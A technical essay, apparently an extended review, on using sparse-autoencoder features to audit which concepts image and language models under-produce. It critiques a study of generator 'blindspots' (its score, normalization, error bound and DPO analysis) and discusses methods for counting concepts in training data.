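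This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and higher when more features were allowed to be active. The two studies differed in autoencoder design, frequency range and especially dictionary size, and any of these might explain the disagreement. So an auditor cannot infer a feature's sensitivity from the type of dictionary it came from.

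Paraphrase matters because models word things differently from their reference data. If every mention of a concept in the outputs were a paraphrase of one on which the feature fires in the reference data, a sensitivity of 0.585 would make the concept look 41 percent rarer than it is. A feature that doesn't fire on a paraphrase isn't always faulty, since, as Huang and colleagues note, some features track wording that the paraphrase removes. Sensitivity can also differ between versions of a model, because fine-tuning can change what a feature responds to.

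### Which concepts get a feature at all

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and the training loss favours common concepts. Suppose that representing a concept properly reduces the squared error by $m^2$ on each token where it occurs. If the concept occurs on a share $c$ of tokens, a feature for it lowers the average loss by about $c\,m^2$, ignoring the sparsity penalty. That is $10^{-3}m^2$ for a concept that occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and $10^{-6}m^2$ for one that occurs on 1 in a million.

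A feature for the rare concept also competes with features that refine the common one. An extra feature that distinguishes varieties of the common concept, and so removes a further 1 percent of that concept's error, is worth $10^{-5}m^2$, still ten times as much as the first feature for the rare concept. This would explain how the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues could have eleven features for San Francisco and none for about 40 percent of London's boroughs.

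Templeton and colleagues searched for a concept's feature by giving the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so a concept had an even chance of having a feature there if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

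A concept without a feature of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. An auditor could not use either feature's firing frequency to determine how often the city appears.

The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the model's own, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a missing feature meant that the model had barely learned the concept or that the autoencoder had seen too few examples of it. This ambiguity is serious when researchers train the autoencoder on the model's own outputs, as Sreelatha and colleagues do for images. A concept that the model suppresses is rare in those outputs and may get no feature, but so may a concept that is naturally rare.

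Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover common concepts more readily than rare ones, using artificial activations whose true composition they knew. Each activation was the sum of an average of 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic version, the directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. The fourth, which uses the $K$-largest rule, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

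Autoencoders can miss directions for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every direction the same frequency, the $K$-largest design recovered 99.9 percent of them, but another design recovered only three out of 3,200. In Sreelatha and colleagues' artificial data, firing frequency closely matched true frequency, which shows that the count can be a good guide when the autoencoder has found the right factors, but these experiments suggest that it often fails to find them.

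One remedy is to train a specialised autoencoder on data in which the concept is less rare. If a concept occurs on 1 token in a million in general text but 1 in 1,000 in writing about gardens, the relationship that Templeton and colleagues found suggests that a dictionary trained on garden writing would need roughly a thousand live features, instead of a million, to have an even chance of including the concept. This assumes that the chance depends on the concept's frequency in the autoencoder's own training data. The auditor must then measure how often the feature fires on ordinary data, because the concept's frequency in the specialised data depends on how the auditor selected that data.

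A more general version of this approach trains the autoencoder on varied activations instead of activations from one topic. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with a method that favours activations unlike those already chosen. Autoencoders trained with the second method had higher interpretability scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. The scores are averages over many features, so they don't establish that the more varied data produced features for rare concepts.

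### Absorption

A feature can clearly represent a concept and still fail to fire on some examples of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced one pattern of such failures to the sparsity penalty. This pattern arises when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the activation for "short" has two perpendicular components of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the word itself. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each component rebuilds the activation exactly by firing both at strength 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two components, firing it alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. This lowers the loss, provided the "starts with S" feature stays off whenever the word is "short".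 That feature still fires on other words that begin with S, so its examples look correct even though it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues say that the "short" feature has absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

They first reproduced this with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. They then made one concept, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25 percent. The feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

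Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for "short" fires instead. Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "short" feature's information about the first letter, even though the main feature did not fire.

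They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption can mislead an audit by affecting the reference descriptions and the model's descriptions differently. Suppose garden ornaments appear in 10 percent of both sets, but the ornament is a sundial in a fifth of the reference cases and three fifths of the model's. If a "sundial" feature has absorbed "garden ornament", so that the ornament feature doesn't fire on sundials, the ornament feature fires on 8 percent of the reference descriptions and 4 percent of the model's. It would look to the auditor as if the model mentioned ornaments half as often, when it had only shifted towards sundials.

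### Different training runs, different features

Before drawing conclusions from the rarely firing features in one dictionary, an auditor should check whether another dictionary also contains them. Thousands of these features can be nearly identical, which makes them closer to one observation than to thousands. The ultra-rare features in an outside replication of Bricken and colleagues' work are an extreme case. A single input activated 95 percent of them, and removing them all lowered the reconstruction score only from 92 to 91 percent.

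In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

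The unstable group fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable group. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even after adjusting for how often each group fired.

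Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the runs divided it into individual features differently. The researchers therefore do not conclude that these features are noise. This result partly defends the method, because the information is reproducible even where its division into features is not. But it gives little support to counts of how often a single feature fires, because a different random start could assign the same occurrences to two features or merge them with something else.

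Training on more data makes autoencoders' features match more often, though the improvement is slow. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features had a strict one-to-one match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the larger run's well before the features matched. They also prove that the features will eventually match under certain conditions, one of which is that the training objective has a single best set of features. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that this condition may fail specifically for less frequent features.

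### How well random features score

To test whether good benchmark scores are evidence that a dictionary as a whole is reliable, Korznikov and colleagues deliberately limited what their autoencoders could learn. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so that training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

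| Measure | Fully trained | Best-performing random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline was generally the most competitive, but it is not wholly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by at most 37 degrees. The stricter baselines were worse at reconstruction, explaining about 58 and 60 percent of the variance. Even so, about 30 percent of the features with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

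Poor benchmarks may account for some of the narrow gaps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisier than expected and less able to distinguish between autoencoders. If a benchmark can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one, a near-tie with a random baseline is weak evidence that the trained dictionary is bad, and equally weak evidence that a particular feature detects its concept.

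A related experiment randomised the model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, so an autoencoder can pick out recurring words from them. This weakens a step in the argument for suppression, because a readable feature for a concept shows only that the activations carry some trace of it. The auditor needs separate evidence that the model learned the concept.

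*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its features. Successful steering would show that a feature's direction influences the model, but a direction can work well for steering even if the encoder misses half of the concept's occurrences. Steering results therefore don't establish that counting a feature's firings shows how often the concept occurs.

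### Checks on a particular feature

The most direct check is to measure the feature's errors on labelled examples. An auditor could estimate the false-alarm rate from inputs without the concept, but confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 of them with no firing at all. It is easier to read a sample of the inputs on which the feature fires and calculate its precision, the share that really contain the concept. The concept's true rate is then

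$$c = \frac{\nu \times \text{precision}}{s}$$

In the opening example, precision is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent, and the formula returns the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. After the model halves its use of the concept, the raw firing frequency falls by only 19 percent, but precision falls to 23 percent and the formula returns 0.5 in 10,000.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the auditor must find examples of the concept without using the feature. If the concept occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs, the auditor would have to read about a million random inputs to find 100 examples. Searching by keyword or image caption is quicker but favours obvious examples. The auditor also needs examples from both sets, since sensitivity may differ between them. If the concept rarely appears in the model's ordinary outputs, the auditor can ask the model for examples directly and get them in the model's own style,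 provided it can produce them.

With 100 labelled examples from each set and a sensitivity of about 0.6, the ratio of the two sensitivities is uncertain by roughly 23 percent either way. That is precise enough to rule out uneven detection as the only cause of a 50 percent drop in the count, but not of a 20 percent drop.

The same labelled examples can train a supervised probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise the concept from the network's full activations. Chanin and colleagues used such probes for initial letters, and no autoencoder feature matched them on average. If the probe detects the concept in outputs where the feature is silent, and a person confirms that the concept is there, missed detections explain at least part of the low count. If the probe doesn't detect it either, real under-production becomes more likely. The probe also makes mistakes, so it needs to be tested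 on examples held back from training and, for a rare concept, corrected for false alarms in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. An auditor who uses the labels to choose the best feature runs the same risk.

An easier check is to compare the dictionary with a second one, trained from a different random start or at a different size. In each dictionary, the auditor finds all the features that seem related to the concept and counts the inputs on which at least one of them fires. This reduces the problems of splitting and absorption, because an occurrence that one feature misses may activate a narrower one. If the two dictionaries give very different counts for the same inputs, at least one of them is a poor measure of the concept.

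The overlap between the occurrences found by the two dictionaries gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose each dictionary finds 60 occurrences, after the auditor has removed false alarms by hand, and 36 of these are the same. The second dictionary has then found 36/60, or 60 percent, of the occurrences found by the first. If the dictionaries miss occurrences independently, the second has presumably found 60 percent of all occurrences, so the total would be 60/0.6, or 100. Two dictionaries trained with the same objective will probably miss some of the same occurrences, which makes this estimate too low. If they found 54 occurrences in common, the same calculation would give a total of only 67, even if the real number were still 100. Labelled examples found without either dictionary would reveal the underestimate.

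## Comparing generated images with real ones

Anyone auditing an image generator for missing concepts can naturally compare its output with the kind of images it learned from. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of what generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, fail to produce. Bohacek and colleagues connect their work to this study. They describe earlier research on the problem, known as mode collapse, as concerned with whole images that a model fails to produce. They look instead for single missing concepts, such as a white background behind an object.

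Their best evidence comes from prompting two generators directly for concepts that seemed missing. The score used to select those concepts is much harder to interpret.

### One caption, two images

The study used 10,000 pairs of images and captions from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion pairs scraped from the web. The researchers gave each caption to four generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, so every real image had four generated counterparts. All four generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little at each step, guided by the caption.

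The researchers then ran the real and generated images through DINOv2, a separate network that had learned to represent images without human labels and played no part in generating them. They passed its activations to a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. The features therefore come from DINOv2's representations of the images rather than from the generators'.

According to its model card (Bohacek, *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k*), the autoencoder was trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard research collection. DINOv2 turns each photograph into 261 tokens, and the autoencoder applies the $K$-largest rule with $K = 5$. The design is "archetypal", meaning that each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations. This reduces the features' dependence on the random starting point, a weakness that Gerasimov and colleagues measured in ordinary autoencoders.

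Comparing generated images with real ones still depends on the autoencoder and the vision network used to read them. LAION contains many product shots, documents and drawings, and a concept that ImageNet lacks may have no feature in the autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, 2025) argues that an autoencoder determines what can be seen at all. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) compared 60 autoencoders trained on the same photographs through five vision networks, and reports that the choice of network dominated the variation in results. Bohacek and colleagues accept that their analysis will miss concepts that DINOv2 and the autoencoder represent poorly.

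The researchers named the features they present by hand, after looking at the images and regions where each one was most active. They also tried naming features with ChatGPT-4o. When they showed it an image of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap marking the wood, it named the ring. It gave the right answer once they hid everything except the wood.

Using the same captions for both sets removes the most obvious form of context mismatch. Many captions leave out most of what is in the picture. A faithful model would still draw unmentioned objects, such as bird feeders, at the right average rate, but the sampling settings interfere with this. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the software multiplies the difference by a chosen factor, here 7.5 for three of the models and 4 for Kandinsky. This ties the image more closely to the caption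 but usually reduces variety, and it may make objects that the caption doesn't mention rarer than they are in the distribution the model learned. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison with lower factors to find out how much of a shortage comes from this.

The real images also don't perfectly represent the training data. LAION-5B's original release is no longer available because it contained illegal and harmful material, so the researchers drew from a filtered English-language subset. They kept only images whose web addresses still worked. If shops take down product photographs sooner than museums take down paintings, the surviving images contain too few products.

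### A score built on averages

Write $r_k$ for the mean activation of feature $k$ over the real images and $g_k$ for its mean over the generated ones. Bohacek and colleagues define the energy difference as

$$\delta(k) = \sigma(g_k - r_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_k - r_k)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two means are equal, the score is 0.5. A concept that scores above 0.9 is an exaggerated blindspot, and one that scores below 0.1 is a suppressed blindspot.

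The score depends on the difference between the two means, not on their ratio. This matters a great deal for rare concepts. Setting $\delta$ equal to 0.1 gives

$$g_k - r_k = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = -2.20$$

Activations cannot be negative, so a score of 0.1 requires a real mean of at least 2.20, even if the generated mean is zero. The paper's appendix describes activations that are mostly near zero, with a few as high as 10. If every appearance of a concept produced an activation of 10, the concept would have to appear in 22 percent of the real images to score 0.1 when the model never draws it. A concept that appeared in one real image in 1,000 would have a real mean of 0.01, and its score would be 0.4975 if the model never drew it.

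| Share of real images | Share of generated images | Rate ratio | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 0.4 | 0.083 |
| 22% | 0% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0% | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 0.4975 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.500 |

The table is based on an assumed activation of 10 wherever the concept appears. A common concept counts as suppressed even though the model still draws it fairly often. If a concept is rare, the results are almost the same whether the model never draws it or reproduces it perfectly.

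$\delta$ also doesn't separate how often a feature fires from how strongly. If a concept appears in half the images in each set, but with an activation of 10 in the real ones and 5 in the generated ones, the score is 0.076. The concept would count as suppressed although its frequency hasn't changed. The reader could respond more weakly because the generated version is smaller or drawn in another style.

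Bohacek and colleagues give a second expression for $\delta$ and present it as equal to the first. It is the generated probability of the concept divided by the sum of the real and generated probabilities, where the probability for a set of images $D$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_{x \in D} \xi_k(x))$ and $\xi_k(x)$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $x$. With $n$ images in each set, this works out as

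$$\frac{e^{-n g_k}}{e^{-n r_k} + e^{-n g_k}} = \sigma\big(n(r_k - g_k)\big)$$

The second expression reverses the sign of the first. In the physics the formula comes from, a high-energy state is improbable, but a high activation means the concept is present. The second expression also uses totals where the first uses means, which makes it far too sensitive. With everything else equal, one additional real image with an activation of 3 would move the score from 0.5 to 0.95. The published examples fit the direction of the first expression, in which missing concepts score low.

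### How a bird feeder could score below 0.1

Bird feeders presumably appear in far fewer than 22 percent of web images, yet the researchers list them as a suppressed blindspot. Something must have enlarged the difference before it reached the sigmoid.

The appendix mentions a temperature, a constant that conventionally divides the difference. It was 0.8 for the main results and 0.4 for the analysis of rare concepts, which lowers the 22 percent to about 18 and 9 percent, respectively, not nearly enough. At a temperature of 0.8, the activation would have to be about 1,760 for a concept that appears in one image in 1,000 and then disappears.

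The appendix also says that the researchers apply the sigmoid "during normalization", but does not define the normalization. The caption of their histogram places suppressed concepts to the left of zero, although the formula puts the dividing line at 0.5, so they may have plotted a rescaled quantity. Two plausible rescalings would lead to quite different readings of the results.

One is to take the logarithm of the ratio of the means. The sigmoid of $\ln(g_k/r_k)$ is

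$$\frac{g_k}{g_k + r_k}$$

which falls below 0.1 when the generated mean is less than a ninth of the real one. This would fit the researchers' description of $\delta$ as a measure of relative prevalence, and it would flag a rare concept that vanished. It would also flag a concept that happened to appear once in the real set and never in the generated set, which, as the Poisson example showed, is a common result of chance.

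The other is to divide every difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all 32,000 concepts. If most differences are tiny, even the bird feeder concept could stand out. At a temperature of 0.8, the threshold of 0.1 would lie 1.76 standard deviations below zero. But dividing by the standard deviation guarantees that some concepts will look extreme. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 4 percent of the concepts, or roughly 1,250, would count as suppressed, even in a comparison between two sets of real photographs.

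The meaning of the 0.1 threshold depends on the normalization. It might indicate that a concept was almost completely lost, or only that it changed more than most. The researchers' proof that $\delta$ ranks concepts in the same order as the difference of means doesn't help, because rescaling concepts differently changes that order.

They also derive a bound on the sampling error of $\delta$, using a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality. It considers how much the estimate could move if one image were replaced. If activations lie between 0 and $M$, replacing one image changes a mean by at most $M/n$, and the sigmoid reduces the change to a quarter of that or less. Squaring these changes and adding them over all $2n$ images gives $M^2/8n$. The probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

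$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{M^2/8n}\right) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{16 n \varepsilon^2}{M^2}\right)$$

The published bound has 32 in place of 16, apparently because the last step counts $n$ images where there are $2n$. With $M = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the corrected formula allows an error of 0.048 at 95 percent confidence, against 0.034 in the published one. (The derivation also treats the real and generated images as independent, although they share captions. Taking each pair as one unit raises the figure to 0.068.)

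Whichever figure one uses, the bound limits the absolute error. For a concept found in one real image in 1,000, the difference between perfect reproduction and total absence is only 0.0025. An error of 0.048 is about 19 times as large. Actual errors for rare concepts will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound can't support the claim that 10,000 images are enough to identify missing rare concepts.

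### Patterns across the four models

For all four models, the histogram of scores has a longer tail on the suppressed side. Skewness, a measure of this asymmetry, is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative when the tail of low values is longer. It was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. Bohacek and colleagues interpret this as a consistent tendency to omit concepts.

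Negative skewness can occur even if the average concept is no rarer in the generated images than in the real ones. The autoencoder allows only a fixed number of active features for each input, so when one feature stops firing, another can take its place. If every input in both sets uses the full number, the total number of firings is the same in both. A long lower tail then means a few features fire much less often in the generated images and many others fire slightly more often.

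The choice of reader may also contribute to the pattern. Every feature in the dictionary represents something that occurs in real photographs. If generated images have traits that photographs lack, such as an unnaturally smooth texture, the dictionary may have no feature for them, so it can record what generators leave out in more detail than what they add. The preprint only compares real images with generated ones. Comparing two sets of real images would show how much of the skewness comes from chance, and comparing photographs with human drawings would show how much comes from a change of style alone.

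Kandinsky had the mildest skewness and the lowest setting for how closely images follow their captions. This is consistent with higher settings removing incidental objects, but Kandinsky differs from the other models in too many other ways for the evidence to be more than suggestive.

The researchers also asked whether the models miss the same concepts. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, while the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. The researchers conclude that some blindspots are universal, probably because of the data, and that others are specific to individual models.

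The lower figures need a baseline, because every model's score uses the same real images. Suppose that all the generators were perfect and every difference between means were due to chance. Let the chance error in the real mean have variance $v$, and let the error in each generated mean be independent with the same variance. If a concept happens to be unusually common in the real sample, it will look under-produced in every model at once. The correlation between two models' scores would be

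$$\frac{v}{v + v} = 0.5$$

Correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 are therefore not in themselves evidence that the models share blindspots. They may still reflect some real agreement, since the largest differences affect a correlation most, and for common concepts those differences owe little to chance. Using a different set of real images for each model would separate real agreement from the effect of using the same images. The correlation of 0.82 is too high to be explained by that effect, but the two Stable Diffusion models are so similar in design and training that their agreement doesn't point to a particular cause.

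The researchers arranged all the features on a two-dimensional map, placing those with similar activity together, and the suppressed features formed clusters. They take this as a sign that blindspots have structure, but duplication among features could equally explain the clusters. If ten features respond to slightly different parts of a bird feeder, they will sit together on the map, and one missing object will produce ten low scores.

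Individual examples are more informative. All four models failed to reproduce areas of solid white on documents, even when the caption specified them. Rarity seems an unlikely reason, since the web has many scanned pages and product shots on white backgrounds. A frying pan was missing only from Kandinsky's images. All four models also exaggerated the shadows under animals, making them heavy and almost black. The researchers looked for a concept that only one model exaggerated and found no clear case.

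*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) searched for visual attributes that one generator produces more often than another. It found, for instance, that PixArt tended to add wet streets when a prompt mentioned loneliness. Few captions mention loneliness, so this tendency would hardly affect an average over 10,000 images. A concept that a model leaves out only in certain contexts would be just as hard to see in $\delta$.

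Finally, Bohacek and colleagues examined which features appear together. The generated images contained about as many distinct pairs as the real ones, but many of the pairs were different. With 32,000 features there are about 512 million possible pairs, most of them far rarer than either member. Two samples of real photographs would also differ in many of their pairs, so this result also needs a comparison between two sets of real photographs.

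### Rarity and error on the same images

The analysis most relevant to rare features plots each concept's score against the number of real images on which its feature fires. Errors were small for common concepts and large for rare ones, especially on the suppressed side. The researchers infer that many blindspots come from the long tail of concepts in the data, and suggest giving rare concepts more weight in training.

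The stated formula could not produce this result, because under it only common concepts can show a large shortage. At the temperature of 0.4 used for this plot, a concept found in one real image in 1,000 would score 0.494 if it vanished. The large shortages the plot shows for rare concepts must therefore come from the normalization. Any normalization that enlarges differences for rare concepts also enlarges their chance errors.

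Chance errors alone would produce a pattern like the one in the plot. The researchers take each concept's frequency from the same 10,000 images they use to calculate its error, so regression to the mean applies. The earlier Poisson example gave every concept the same true rate. With more realistic rates, one can calculate how the shortage varies with the recorded count.

Suppose that the number of concepts with an expected count near $\mu$ is proportional to $1/\mu^2$. This is a form of Zipf's law, which roughly describes the frequencies of words. There are then many more very rare concepts than moderately rare ones. Multiplying this by the Poisson probability of seeing a concept $x$ times shows how likely each true value is, given the count:

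$$P(\mu \mid x) \propto \frac{1}{\mu^2} \times \mu^x e^{-\mu} = \mu^{x-2} e^{-\mu}$$

For any count $x$ of two or more, the mean of this distribution is $x - 1$. A perfect model would therefore draw a concept that appeared $x$ times in the real sample only $x - 1$ times on average, because some concepts with that count are rarer ones that appeared that often by chance.

| Appearances in real images | Expected appearances in generated images | Apparent rate ratio |
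|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

A perfect model would seem to halve the frequency of concepts that appeared twice and barely change the frequency of common ones. The shared captions would weaken this effect but not remove it, because many objects appear in images without being mentioned in the captions.

Generators probably handle rare concepts worse than common ones, since a model is unlikely to learn an object as reliably from fifty pictures as from fifty thousand. But without a second set of real images, the plot can't show how strong the relationship between rarity and quality is.

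### Preference training

Training that follows the main round is an obvious possible cause of suppression. Bohacek and colleagues examined one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which they describe as a safety fine-tuning protocol. DPO trains the model on pairs of outputs, making the kind people preferred more likely than the other. The researchers compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version fine-tuned with DPO.

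For each caption, they measured the distance between the real and generated images' feature activations. The version with preference training had a lower median distance and a narrower spread. They conclude that DPO brings the model's concepts closer to the training distribution and reduces both over- and under-activation of individual concepts. This would count against the idea that preference training suppresses concepts.

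The distance between paired images is a poor measure of that, because it can improve when a model drops a concept completely. Take a caption that doesn't mention fences, and suppose that a share $q$ of the real images that fit it contain one. A faithful model also draws a fence in a share $q$ of cases, but usually not in the same ones. It mismatches the real image when one picture has a fence and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

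$$2q(1 - q)$$

A model that never draws fences mismatches the real image only when that image has one, which happens with probability $q$. This mismatch rate is lower than the faithful model's whenever $q$ is below one half. If a fifth of the images have fences, the faithful model mismatches in 32 percent of cases and the model that never draws them in 20 percent.

A model that always produces the most typical image for a caption can therefore match the real images more closely, pair by pair, than one with the correct variety. Bohacek and colleagues mention earlier researchers who argued that post-training makes outputs less diverse, and a loss of diversity could produce their narrower histogram. They also found that their closest pairs included images the model had copied from memorised templates, such as repeated outlines of clothing.

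The appendix describes a slightly different calculation, which applies the sigmoid to each feature's difference and then takes the mean. If those differences keep their signs, shortages of some concepts cancel excesses of others. Either way, the result does not show whether preference training made any particular concept rarer. That would require comparing each concept's frequency before and after the training.

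### Asking for bird feeders and DVD discs

Until this point, the models had generated images from captions. The researchers then prompted pairs of models directly for concepts that $\delta$ had flagged in one model but not the other. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts highlighting each concept, and each model generated five images per prompt, or 250 per concept. The autoencoder ranked the images by how strongly the concept's feature fired, and people then reviewed all of them.

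Kandinsky failed to produce bird feeders but produced glossy DVD discs, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 did the reverse. The failed images sometimes contained part of the object, such as a string or holder without the feeder, or a round hole without the disc.

This is much better evidence than the scores. The prompts asked for the concept, so context mismatch can't explain its absence. People looked at the pictures, so a feature that misses real bird feeders can't explain it either. If the concept were only naturally rare, as in the sundial example, we would expect the model to draw it when asked. Each model is also a control for the other. A different generator drew the object, so the prompts must have been adequate and the object possible to draw.

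The images were new, so any chance events that may have led the researchers to pick these concepts did not affect the result. They describe the result in words and show example images but do not report the number of successes. If there were none in 250 independent images, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the success rate. However, images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and treating the 50 prompts as the independent units raises the bound to 6 percent. Both bounds are far below the success rate one would expect of a model that had learned the concept well.

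Two concepts are a small sample from 32,000, and the researchers presumably chose clear cases. The test confirms that $\delta$ can identify real failures, but it doesn't show how many of the other flagged concepts are false alarms. Testing a random selection of them would have shown this.

The remaining explanations are weak learning and a suppression strong enough to defeat a direct request. The fragments fit weak learning better. A model that has learned a few associations with the words "bird feeder" might well draw a string and a hook, but it is less clear why a mechanism that suppresses bird feeders would let these through. It is also possible that the model learned what the object looks like but not its name. It would then fail every written request because it lacks the link between word and image.

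Bohacek and colleagues select concepts that we can reasonably expect the models to have seen in training. If Kandinsky and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on the same data, the opposite results for feeders and discs would be strong evidence that rarity alone does not explain them. The data would have contained enough bird feeders to teach one model and enough discs to teach the other, so the difference would have to come from how the models learned or from something that happened afterwards.

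But the two models may not have been trained on identical data. Bohacek and colleagues describe the four generators as trained on LAION-5B in one place and on LAION-5B "or its subsets/derivatives" in another. A given object can be much more or less common in a subset than in the full dataset. Suppose one in 10,000 of LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs shows a DVD disc, which makes 230,000 pictures. A developer who selects for attractive images might keep 1 percent of these, or 2,300, while one who selects only for resolution might keep half, or 115,000. Both could truthfully say they used LAION, though one model would have been trained on fifty times as many pictures of discs as the other.

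The 10,000 reference images cannot settle this, because they were selected separately from the images used to train either model. One would have to count the bird feeders and discs in the images each developer actually used, including those added in later rounds of training. If Kandinsky's training images included as many bird feeders as Stable Diffusion 1.5's, with equally clear captions, rarity would not explain why only one of the two models can draw a feeder.

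## Comparing outputs with counts in the training data

If the developer has published the training dataset, as with the LAION collections used to train Stable Diffusion, an auditor can count the bird feeders in it instead of relying on a sample of web images. The comparison can still be wrong if the counting method misses bird feeders or counts ones that aren't there, or if the prompts mention them less often than the training captions do. In a study of gender and occupations, differences between the prompts and the captions accounted for most of an apparent gap between Stable Diffusion's outputs and its training data.

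### Captions, tags and indexes

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five public datasets of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million pairs. They took the concepts from 27 standard tests of image recognition, retrieval and generation. To search the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contain each word. For a phrase such as "bird feeder", the program looks up "bird" and "feeder" separately and keeps the captions on both lists. This is fast, but it counts a caption about a bird perched on a cattle feeder and misses one about a "seed dispenser for finches". It also misses any bird feeder shown in a picture captioned "our garden in spring".

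Image tagging finds objects that captions leave out. Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a model that checks each picture against a list of described concepts. RAM++ can only find concepts on that list, and it can tag pictures wrongly. In a dataset of 400 million pictures, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 4,000 wrongly tagged pictures, which could be more than the number that actually show a rare object.

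The third count includes only the pairs in which the caption search and the tagger both found the concept. This removes many false alarms but drops real occurrences that either method misses. Requiring both also matters because captions and pictures often disagree. In 5 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset, the two methods found no concept in common.

An auditor may need more than one of these counts. The image count is the natural reference for how often a faithful model should draw bird feeders without being asked. The matched count is more relevant to whether the model can draw one on request, because a picture of a feeder with a caption that doesn't mention it shows the model what feeders look like but not what they are called.

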